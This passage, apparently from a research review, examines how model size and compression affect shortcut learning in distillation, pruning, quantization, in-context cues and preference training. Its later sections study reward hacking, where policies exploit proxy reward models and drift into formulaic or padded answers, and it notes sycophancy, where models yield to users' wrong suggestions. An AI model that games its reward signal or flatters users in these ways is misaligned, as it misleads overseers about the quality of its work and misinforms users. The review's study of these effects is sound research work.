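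The examples used for distillation can matter more than the student's size. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) describes distilling image models on data with an artificial cue. Simple methods produced students with near-chance accuracy on test data, while a method that matched the student's internal strategy to the teacher's kept accuracy high.

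Changing what the student copies can help too. Du and colleagues softened the teacher's probabilities on easy examples by raising each one to a power $d$ below 1 and rescaling them to add up to 1. If the teacher gives three labels 98%, 1% and 1%, a power of 0.5 turns these into about 83%, 8% and 8%, so training pushes the student less strongly toward confidence in the cue. On hard examples, $d$ is close to 1 and the probabilities barely change. This method raised the 40% pruned network's HANS score from 54.7% to 58.6%, with no loss on MNLI, and MiniLM's HANS score from 51.4% to 57.8%. Both came close to BERT-base's 59.8%, so their capacity had not been the main obstacle.

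*Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer* (2026) presents a method that pushes the student away from the features of an early version of the teacher, on the theory that these are mostly shortcuts. The method improved on ordinary distillation for 12 of 13 teacher–student pairs, but the results suggested that severely compressed students may need simple cues to tell the classes apart.

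### Pruning that does no harm

Other pruning methods can avoid the damage that Hooker and colleagues found. In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) pruned five image networks by six methods, removing 50% to 95% of the weights. They tested the pruned networks on CIFAR-10 and on copies of its images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog.

Two traditional methods, including the gradual pruning that Hooker and colleagues had used, again reduced accuracy on corrupted pictures. Two "rewinding" methods moderately improved it. One trains the network, prunes it, resets the surviving weights to their values from early in training, and trains it again. The other resets only the learning-rate schedule. The last two methods leave the random starting weights untrained and search for a subset that already performs the task. These gave the largest gains on corrupted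 pictures, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on clean ones. At high levels of pruning, they worked better when the starting network was larger.

Hooker and colleagues' result therefore depends partly on how they pruned. However, compression can make a model better at coping with noise but worse at ignoring misleading backgrounds. Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, found this when they quantized ten models that match images with text. Accuracy on noisy and otherwise corrupted pictures improved by an average of 8.9% in relative terms, but reliance on backgrounds grew on CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs, some with misleading backgrounds.

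The table gives the increase, in percentage points, in the share of accuracy that a model loses when the background misleads.

| Method | 8-bit weights | 6-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding after training | 2.6 | 2.8 | 12.5 |
| Rounding with further training | 1.6 | 2.1 | 9.1 |
| Rotation before rounding, with further training | −0.1 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

Bouguerra and colleagues attribute the increase to the loss of weak signals. The rounding error is about the same size everywhere, so it swamps components of the network's internal features that vary little between pictures. Those components carry fine detail, including the detail that separates a wolf from the snow around it. They also carry some noise, and losing it would explain why the same models cope better with corrupted pictures. Rotation preserves more of the fine detail by mixing the features before rounding, so that a few extreme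 values no longer force the rounding steps to be large.

This resembles the effect of availability during training. Part of the increase may be arithmetic, though. If a model scores 80% on usual backgrounds and 60% on misleading ones, and quantization lowers both scores by 10 points, the share of its accuracy lost on misleading backgrounds rises from 25% to 29%, although the gap stays at 20 points. This effect could account for much of the small increase at 8 bits, but is less likely to explain all of the increase at 4 bits.

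Training can also produce networks that do not rely on shortcuts and stay accurate after pruning. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate, the size of each training step, on parity tasks, the stars and moons described earlier, coloured digits, Waterbirds, CelebA and several other datasets. On most of these, they measured accuracy on test data in which the cue no longer predicts the label, then deleted 10% to 90% of the units and recorded how much of that accuracy remained.

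Networks trained with large learning rates were more accurate without the cue and kept more of their accuracy after pruning. A floor effect can't easily explain this, because it should have made the networks trained with small rates look easier to prune. Barsbey and colleagues argue that large learning rates help because they make the network confident in the cue early. Each example that contradicts the cue then produces a large error, which pushes the network strongly towards the core feature.

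Their results show that a network doesn't need all its units to use the core feature. Because the network was already robust before pruning, the results are not evidence that pruning reduces reliance on a shortcut.

### Compressed language models

The pattern in BERT holds only partly for recent language models. Light quantization usually changes little. Heavy compression does clear damage, but much of that damage looks more like guessing than greater reliance on shortcuts.

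Few recent studies use HANS. Most use BBQ, a set of questions about social groups. In its ambiguous questions, the text does not contain the answer, so the right choice is "unknown". The other two choices are a stereotyped answer and one that goes against the stereotype. The stereotype is the misleading cue. A model that guesses at random among the three gives the stereotyped answer a third of the time.

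*Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) tested three language models on 12,148 such questions before and after pruning. Its main pruning method, Wanda, ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the typical strength of its input. The table shows the effect of removing 70% of the weights. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Stereotyped answers | "Unknown" answers | Stereotyped share of the remaining answers |
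|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 6.5% → 33.2% | 92.9% → 33.7% | 92% → 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.2% → 40.5% | 60.5% → 26.5% | 71% → 55% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% → 38.1% | 79.8% → 27.0% | 74% → 52% |

After pruning, stereotyped answers became much more common, which Rath and Maliakkal describe as amplified bias. But Gemma's figures after pruning are almost exactly what random guessing would produce. When any of the three models chose a group, the stereotype predicted its choice less well than before. Pruning mainly removed the models' ability to recognise that the text does not give enough information to answer the question.

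In one result well above the rate expected from guessing, Mistral-7B gave stereotyped answers 51.9% of the time after half of its weights were removed. Its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3.5%, so a perplexity check would have missed the change. The same pruning barely changed the other two models' rates.

In a companion study, *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), Rath and Maliakkal took the questions on which a model had never given a stereotyped answer in five attempts, and measured what share got at least one stereotyped answer after quantization. The share was under 1% at 8 bits, 2.2% to 5.6% at 4 bits, and 6.0% to 21.1% at 3 bits. This measure is very sensitive to random errors, since a model that guessed at random every time would give at least one stereotyped answer on 87% of the questions. From full precision to 3 bits, "unknown"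 answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1% on average, while the stereotyped share of the remaining answers fell from about 74% to 66%.

The number of bits kept or weights deleted is a poor guide to how much compression damages a model. *UniComp* (Von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared several techniques on Llama-3.1-8B, which had 79.2% accuracy on BBQ before compression. It scored 76.1% after compression with AWQ, a 4-bit method, but only 56.8% with an 8-bit method that also rounds the network's intermediate values. Pruning half the weights with Wanda reduced accuracy to 50.5%, and two distilled versions scored about 44%. But the same pruning reduced Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy only from 83.1% to 79.4%.

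One distilled version of Llama kept almost all of the original's accuracy on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge (60.9% against 61.4%), but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped from 76.8% to 30.0%. If compression damages multi-step reasoning more than recall, a model should be more likely to lose a core feature that requires such reasoning than a simple cue. BBQ accuracy alone can't confirm this, because it doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistakes.

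A simpler cue is the position of an answer in a list. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The smallest scored 97.5% on one test when the correct answer always came first and 0.5% when it always came last, so it was choosing almost entirely by position. Quantizing to 4 bits significantly changed the preference for the first answer in all eight models, raising it in five and lowering it in three.

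The scoring method could even reverse the apparent effect of quantization. On the same questions, quantization raised one 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 9.8 points when Abbas and colleagues scored each answer separately, but lowered it by 13.6 points when the model chose a letter from a list. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *The Benchmark Illusion* that heavily pruned models can often pick the right answer from a list but fail to produce it themselves. Multiple-choice tests such as BBQ can therefore miss part of the damage.

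Pruning can also weaken a cue's effect if the weights are chosen for that purpose. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports how often a language model gives way when a user suggests a wrong answer or doubts a correct one. Deleting a small set of targeted weights cut the rate from 57.4% to 37.5%, and worked about as well on a dataset not used to choose the weights. Randomly pruning the same amount left the rate at 57.4%.

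## Larger language models can be quicker to pick up a cue in the prompt

A language model can pick up a shortcut from its prompt, without any change to its weights. For in-context learning, a user writes a prompt with a few worked examples, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by an unlabelled review. The model infers the task from the examples and labels the new review. If every positive example ends with the same word, the model may treat that word as the sign of a positive review.

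To use such a cue, a model has to detect, within a single prompt, that the word goes with the label, and then give the word more weight than the content of the review. Training gives a network thousands of small updates in which to find a cue, whereas a prompt may contain only four examples. A weak model can therefore ignore a cue because it failed to detect it, rather than because it gave more weight to the review's content.

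### A trigger at the end of a review

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) reported in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* that larger models relied more on cues in the prompt. They believed theirs was the first study of shortcut learning without training. They tested two sizes of GPT-2 and four of OPT, Meta's open model family. Each prompt had four labelled examples, and those with one of the labels ended in a trigger, either a neutral word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the trigger to test texts whose correct label was the other one and measured how far accuracy fell.

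The table gives some of the results in percentage points. SST-2 consists of film reviews and CR of product reviews. The averages cover four datasets for OPT and three for GPT-2.

| Model | SST-2, ordinary accuracy | SST-2, drop with word | CR, drop with sentence | Average drop with word | Average drop with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 50.21% | 0.21 | 42.52 | 1.0 | 18.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 63.32% | 51.12 | 49.65 | 33.7 | 50.2 |
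| OPT-1.3B | 90.08% | 5.75 | 49.76 | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 86.12% | 0.82 | 58.56 | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 93.51% | 8.51 | 49.19 | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| OPT-13B | 96.03% | 20.63 | 34.58 | 18.9 | 32.9 |

Putting the trigger in the prompt's examples but not in the test texts had little effect on accuracy, which changed by less than 5 points in 35 of 36 comparisons.

The GPT-2 comparison is weak evidence about size. GPT-2 base was guessing on SST-2, so it had almost no accuracy to lose (the floor effect again). It could still have fallen below chance by following the trigger, as it did on CR. There, the trigger sentence lowered its accuracy from 52.38% to about 10%, so the model had picked up the cue even though it could not do the task.

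Among the OPT models, the average drop with the word trigger grew mainly because of a jump at 13 billion parameters. The average drop with the sentence trigger hardly grew, and on CR the largest model lost about 15 points less than the smallest. A repeated sentence may be so easy to detect that even a small model picks it up, which would leave a larger one no advantage.

The trend did not appear in a second kind of task either, although Tang and colleagues wrote that it did. The models had to find a film director's name. In the examples, that name was between a pair of signs or words, but in the test texts the pair was around an actor's name instead. With words, the drop shrank from 15.60 points for OPT-1.3B to 6.60 for OPT-13B. With letters, there was no clear trend.

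### Examples that fit two tasks

If the trigger appears in every positive example and no negative one, sorting by sentiment and sorting by the trigger fit the prompt equally well. The words "positive" and "negative" suggest that the user meant sentiment. With labels such as 0 and 1, though, sorting texts by their last word would be a legitimate reading of the task, and it would be unfair to call it a shortcut.

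In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts with 16 examples in which an intended feature, such as whether one sentence implies another, always agreed with a distractor, such as word overlap. They then tested the models on cases where the two disagreed. Outside sentiment tasks, where models already strongly preferred the intended feature, the original GPT-3 followed it 39.5% of the time. An instruction-tuned version, which OpenAI had trained further to follow written requests, did so 59.1% of the time.

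Stating the task in words raised the tuned model's figure by 12.2 points and the original model's by only 1.6. The two models also differed in pretraining data, so instruction tuning may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result shows that a model's choice between two readings depends on its training. An experiment that leaves out the instruction therefore partly measures the model's guess about what the user wants.

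### The trend in later tests

Later tests do not support the claim that larger models generally rely more on shortcuts in prompts. The strongest evidence for it comes from *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), but some results from the same experiments show the opposite. In these experiments, the cue was in the test sentences, and the prompt's three examples were ordinary ones from MNLI. The table shows the accuracy of three sizes of Llama-2-Chat on HANS sentences where the word-overlap rule works and on those where it fails.

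| Prompt | Word-overlap rule | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | works | 76.9% | 99.0% | 66.9% |
| | fails | 40.0% | 42.2% | 40.7% |
| Three examples | works | 66.5% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| | fails | 75.3% | 48.5% | 3.6% |
| Three examples with written reasoning | works | 78.1% | 72.1% | 78.2% |
| | fails | 34.9% | 51.1% | 66.2% |

With plain examples, the 70B model applied the overlap rule almost without exception. When the examples included reasoning and the model wrote out its own before answering, the order of the three model sizes reversed. Without examples, model size made no difference on cases where the rule fails.

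The smallest model's 75.3% probably overstates its skill. It scored 40.2% on ordinary MNLI questions, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. Without examples, it also tended to answer "neutral", which is a safe answer whenever the overlap rule fails.

The choice of examples also had a large effect. On cases where the rule fails, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 83.8% without examples, 38.7% with three examples from MNLI, and 90.3% with three from the HANS-style data. The ordinary MNLI examples seem to have made the model rely more on a rule it had already learned, while the HANS-style examples, which were closer to the test, seem to have made it rely on the rule less.

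Comparisons across model families don't show a steady trend either. With three plain examples, GPT-4 scored 99.3% on cases where the overlap rule fails, and the much smaller ChatGLM3-6B scored 0%. In the newer Llama 3 family, tested without examples, the 70B model did better than the 8B model on word overlap (96.8% against 89.2%) but much worse on a related rule, that a sentence implies any complete clause inside it (11.1% against 40.1%). With written reasoning, the 70B model was slightly ahead on that rule too.

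The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) nonetheless concluded that larger models are more prone to shortcuts. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (Schoch and Ji, 2025) found no consistent trend with model size. Schoch and Ji used the shortest available texts as examples of one label and the longest as examples of the other, and tested OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Tang and colleagues saw their jump only at 13 billion, so these tests could have missed it.

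The two studies suggest that some cues are harder for models to pick up than others. Llama 3 8B generally began to pick up the length cue at around eight examples, and the bias usually grew with more. Tang and colleagues' trigger sentence worked with only two. In a prompt of eight examples, marking just one lowered accuracy more than marking four. This is easier to explain if the models find the one example that resembles the test text and copy its label than if they estimate a correlation.

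Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, also respond to cues. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) tested seven kinds of cue, including misleading examples and a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When the claim about the professor changed its answer, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the claim's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. The experiment measured how often models mention the cues they use, not how cue use varies with model size, so it doesn't show whether larger reasoning models respond more to cues.

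### Noticing the cue and knowing the task

A betting task shows how reliance on a cue can rise and then fall as models improve. It was one of the winners in a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, which McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe. The model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet. In all ten examples, good bets win and bad bets lose. In the test question, the person had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of gaining $5, and won. The expected value is

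$$0.06\times 5-0.94\times 50=-46.70$$

dollars, so taking the bet was a mistake, but a model that goes by the outcome will approve of it.

The smallest models scored at about chance, and many larger ones scored below it. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters.

| Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
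|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| With an added example of written reasoning | 54.9% | 56.5% | 90.8% | 97.1% |

Wei and colleagues suggest that the 1B model could use neither the outcome nor the expected value, the 8B model could use only the outcome, and the largest model could work out the expected value and ignore the outcome. They call this speculative, but it fits the improvement seen when models reasoned in writing, which makes the calculation easier. The 1B model had also trained on about a twentieth as much text as the others, so the models differed in more than size.

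The ability to detect patterns also helps a model follow examples that the user means literally. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in the examples, so that good reviews were labeled "negative". One large instruction-tuned GPT model's accuracy against the usual labels fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly adopted the reversed labels. Small models hardly changed their answers. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise reports that small models never learn the reversal. On two sentiment datasets, about half of their answers matched the reversed labels, as would be expected from guessing. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of zero, but this is uninformative because the measure counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which no answer can do.

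Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured the two influences separately in four sizes of Qwen3. They took the log-probability of the label that the examples call for, minus that of the other label. If $R$ is the pull of the examples and $P$ the pull of the label words' usual meaning, this margin is

$$m_{\text{usual}}=R+P,\qquad m_{\text{reversed}}=R-P.$$

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
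|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull of the examples, $R$ | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| Pull of word meaning, $P$ | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Margin with reversed labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |

Both influences grew with model size, but the influence of the examples grew faster. All four models had the same kinds of components, including attention heads that attend to earlier examples of the same class as the new sentence and copy their labels. The larger models therefore did not need a new mechanism to follow reversed labels.

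The same arithmetic helps to explain the mixed results on shortcuts. Let $T$ be the pull of the intended task and $C$ the pull of the cue. The margin for the correct answer is then $T+C$ when the cue agrees and $T-C$ when it misleads. Suppose, with invented figures, that a small model has $T=1$ and $C=0.5$ and a large one has $T=3$ and $C=2$. The gap between the two margins is four times as wide for the large model, yet its margin on misleading cases is twice as high. If its $T$ were only 1.5, it would get those cases wrong. Better pattern detection raises $C$, but this causes errors on misleading cases only if $C$ exceeds $T$, which depends on how well the model knows the task.

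Some recent results fit this account. In *Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations* (2026), models had to estimate plant counts and other values from images, but often copied values from the prompt instead. Smaller models did this more, apparently because they could not reliably read the images. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports that models with stronger prior knowledge gain less from examples.

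A model also can't use a cue that it doesn't represent internally. In Gao and Gao's tests, the models never became able to use properties such as a word's third letter, however many examples the prompt contained. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) offers a theory in which small models concentrate on the most important features, while large ones cover more features and are therefore easier to distract.

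Training can shift the balance without changing a model's size. Jerry Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning made PaLM less able to follow reversed labels. In the 4B Qwen3 model, however, it strengthened both pulls about equally. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes fine-tuning models on examples whose labels are arbitrary symbols. After this tuning, models of every size tested followed reversed labels much better than instruction-tuned models did, although the fine-tuning data contained no reversed labels.

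## Preference training and the size of the policy and the judge

Most chat models are further trained on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and training moves the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. The preferred answer is often the longer one, so a model can learn to write longer answers instead of better ones.

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate network called the reward model first learns to score answers. It models the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ as $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. A lead of two points means a probability of 88%. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model, called the policy, to maximise

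$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its starting point. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. It is the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become, averaged over the policy's answers. At a divergence of 3, a typical answer is about 20 times as likely as it was at the start.

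A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point, so $\beta$ in effect sets a KL budget. Without a limit, the policy may drift to a point where its score still rises but its answers get worse, a form of reward hacking called over-optimisation. Many recent systems replace the reward model with a language model that grades or compares answers. In both cases, a judge of limited quality supplies the reward.

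### Small policies and long answers

The most direct statement that limited capacity makes a policy rely on simple features comes from Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which need no separate reward model. The policy learns from the comparisons directly, and its own probabilities define an implicit reward:

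$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Training raises this value for preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

The researchers trained Pythia language models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 92,000 comparisons and seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of 256 unseen posts with summaries written by people. As the KL budget grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell. With a wide budget, most runs peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

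At the same settings, the 1B model moved much further from its starting point than the larger models, won fewer comparisons and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to over-optimisation and showed little or none with IPO.

To measure reliance on length, Rafailov and colleagues sampled summaries from each model at several points in training and fitted the regression

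$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\gamma\,|y|+\varepsilon,$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the summary, $\gamma$ is the slope and $\varepsilon$ is whatever length does not explain. The R-squared of this regression is the share of the variation in the log ratio that length accounts for. It was clearly higher for the 1B model than for the two larger ones. At every size, it was also higher when the KL budget was small. The researchers therefore hypothesised that a policy with limited capacity, whether from its size or from its KL budget, extrapolates more strongly from simple features.

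A KL budget limits a network's effective capacity, much as a penalty on large weights does. In Bombari and Mondelli's theory of linear regression, such a penalty made the model put weight on a cue it would otherwise have ignored, which gives some reason to expect a similar effect from a KL budget.

### What the R-squared does and does not show

R-squared measures how much of the variation in the log ratio is explained by length, so it can be high even when a policy only weakly favours long answers. Suppose summary lengths have a standard deviation of 10 tokens (words or parts of words). In a small model, each extra token adds 0.05 to the log ratio, and everything else contributes a standard deviation of 0.3. In a large model, each extra token adds 0.1, and everything else contributes a standard deviation of 2. These invented figures give an R-squared of 74% for the small model and 20% for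 the large one, although the large model's slope is twice as steep. The small model responds mostly to length, which fits the hypothesis, but the large model could still pad its answers more.

The log ratio of a summary also tends to grow with length because it is a sum over tokens, even if the policy has no preference for length. Suppose that summaries average 30 tokens, again with a standard deviation of 10, and that the log ratios of the tokens are independent and normally distributed. If the policy has moved by an average of 0.1 per token, this effect alone gives an R-squared of 14%. At 0.5 per token, it gives 45%. The 1B model moved furthest from its starting point, so some of its higher R-squared may have come from this effect. It can't explain the result for small KL budgets, because it produces a lower R-squared there.

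The regression doesn't separate length from the useful content that a longer summary can contain. A small budget made length more important but also limited over-optimisation, so a high R-squared doesn't by itself mean that the summaries are bad. When Rafailov and colleagues trained the 2.8B model with a correction for length, it still over-optimised, perhaps more than without the correction, so length was not the only feature that training could exploit.

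Preference data cover so few of the possible answers that very different policies can fit them equally well. Suppose one person prefers answer A to answer B and another prefers B to A. If A and B were equally likely before training, the DPO loss is the same for a policy that splits its answers evenly between them as for one that almost always gives a third, unrated answer and gives A and B equally rarely. A bias towards simple features can therefore affect which of these policies training reaches.

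### Separating the policy from the judge

In DPO, one network serves as both policy and reward model, so the Pythia results can't show which role suffered from the lack of capacity. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) varied the two separately in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the true reward. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on pairs of answers labelled by the larger model, and optimised policies against these proxies by reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.

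One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the highest-scoring by a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a true score of 0.48. Of 100 answers, the highest-scoring described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a true score of −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, and the top answer of 30,000 was about potholes and had a true score of 0.55. Averaged over many questions, though, the true score rose and then fell as the number of samples grew.

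To test the effect of policy size, Gao and colleagues optimised a 1.2B and a 6B policy against the 12-million-parameter proxy. The 6B policy started with a higher true score and gained less from training. The two policies' true scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and true score was nearly identical for both. A 3B proxy gave similar results. The researchers had thought the larger policy might exploit the proxy faster. They suggest a larger policy may just be better at modelling the human demonstrations used in the first stage of its training.

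Two policy sizes are too few to rule out a trend, or an abrupt change like those Pan and colleagues found in other environments. Gao and colleagues also considered their models too weak to manipulate a judge actively, and warned against extrapolating to more capable ones.

The 1.2B policy was about as small as the weakest Pythia model, yet it over-optimised no more than a policy five times its size when both had the same judge. The 1B Pythia model may therefore have done badly partly because its implicit reward was poor. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two experiments differ too much in their methods, tasks and model families.

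### The effect of a larger judge

Changing the size of the reward model made a much clearer difference. For policies trained by reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that the true score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The score peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, where it equals $b\,e^{a/b-1}$. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and about the same $a$. With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, for example, the true score peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4. Reducing $b$ to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to a divergence of 20. A modest improvement in the judge can thus allow much more optimisation before the answers get worse.

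More data also helped, but reward models of every size stayed close to chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Larger models did not need noticeably less data to pass this threshold, although the researchers noted that other internal findings disagreed. Beyond it, larger models generally improved faster. Weak evidence suggested that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons are equally hard to exploit, whatever their size. If so, larger judges are harder to exploit mainly because they are more accurate.

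Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit on what a given amount of preference data can achieve. If $\Delta$ is the gain in true reward over the starting policy, then

$$\Delta\le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the true reward across answers, $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 1, the data limit the gain to 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises the limit by only 37%. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, a larger KL budget no longer raises the limit and may only leave more room for over-optimisation.

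This limit doesn't depend on the size of the policy or the judge, but it relies on the strong assumption that the true reward of each answer is an independent random draw, so comparing two answers gives no information about any others. Real reward models generalise from one answer to another, and their capacity affects how well they do it.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70B model as the source of true rewards and tested proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The best achievable reward grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$ for all three, though $\log M$ fitted about as well for the 0.6B proxy. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed 4B model instead of training policies, so the results support the claim about data but don't test the effect of policy size.

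### When the judge is larger than the policy

Enlarging a judge can be worthwhile even when it is already bigger than the policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write short stories, using judges with 0.6 to 14 billion. At each step, the policy wrote two stories, the judge chose between them, and the policy learned from the choice by DPO.

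Some judges gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. A fixed 32B model trained on Reddit votes for stories rated the results on the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons. The table gives the average of each run's five highest ratings.

| Policy | Judge | Judge gives only a verdict | Judge reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1467 | 1326 |
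| 4B | 8B | 1513 | 1488 |
| 4B | 14B | 1630 | 1437 |
| 8B | 4B | 1645 | 1402 |

With judges that gave only a verdict, replacing the 4B judge with a 14B one helped the 4B policy almost as much as doubling the policy's size. With judges that reasoned first, doubling the judge from 4B to 8B helped more than doubling the policy did, but the 14B judge did slightly worse than the 8B one. In a model fitted to all the runs, each doubling of the judge is associated with a gain of 136 points for verdict-only judges and 116 for reasoning ones. These are rough averages over 16 combinations with a single run each.

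Accuracy on a fixed test did not reliably identify the better judge. When comparing stories written by people, reasoning judges agreed with the 32B model more often, yet they produced lower-rated policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. One reasoning judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained a better policy. These results suggest that error on held-out comparisons isn't enough to predict how hard a judge is to exploit. During training, the policy keeps producing new kinds of story that the fixed test doesn't include.

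The ratings are themselves a proxy. The 32B model belongs to the same family as the judges and also gives only a verdict. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare stories from the two kinds of run, it preferred the story from the run with a verdict-only judge in 42 of 80 cases, about half. In one of the highly rated runs, with a 4B policy and a 4B verdict-only judge, 94% of the stories at the peak had the same opening line, so a policy could get a high rating while relying on a formula.

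### Size is a poor guide across different judges

In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested eight reward models on 967 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was good, and the other had a flaw that a careless judge might miss, such as an invented authority, a missing caveat or a polished reply to the wrong question. In the 548 pairs about law, policy and compliance, the two answers had almost the same length on average, so a preference for longer answers could not explain most of the models' errors.

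The table shows how often five of the models preferred the good answer. The last column, calculated from the published rates, leaves out the pairs in which the flawed answer was off topic.

| Reward model | Parameters | All pairs | Without off-topic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6B | 67.5% | 72.2% |
| InternLM2 | 1.8B | 70.0% | 75.2% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 82.8% | 83.1% |
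| Skywork-Llama-3.1 | 8B | 84.1% | 81.5% |
| InternLM2 | 20B | 79.9% | 84.1% |

The 20B model had a lower average than the 3B and 8B models, which Liu and colleagues cite as evidence that scale alone does not solve the problem. They write that it did worse on most of the 13 kinds of flaw, but by their figures, it did better than each of the smaller models on six, worse on five and the same on two. Off-topic answers account for its whole deficit. Within the InternLM2 family, the 20B model scored about ten points higher than the 1.8B one. The results are consistent with the idea that size helps but that differences in training can outweigh its benefit.

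The same experiments suggest that small reward models often represent the relevant features but weight them badly. Such a model scores an answer as $w\cdot h$, where $h$ is the network's internal description of the answer and $w$ is a list of weights. The researchers found the directions in $h$ along which good answers differed from flawed ones that the model had scored too highly, then subtracted the part of $w$ along those directions and left the rest of the network unchanged.

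The edit raised the 0.6B model's average from 67.5% to 79.7%, about the same as the unedited 20B model's. The examples used for the edit came from the same benchmark, though not from the test pairs, so the gain should be smaller elsewhere. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a separate test, the edit raised the 0.6B model's score from 56.9% to 62.0%, close to the unedited 20B model's 62.7%. The 0.6B model's size was therefore not the main obstacle on either test.

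### A larger policy with the same weak judge

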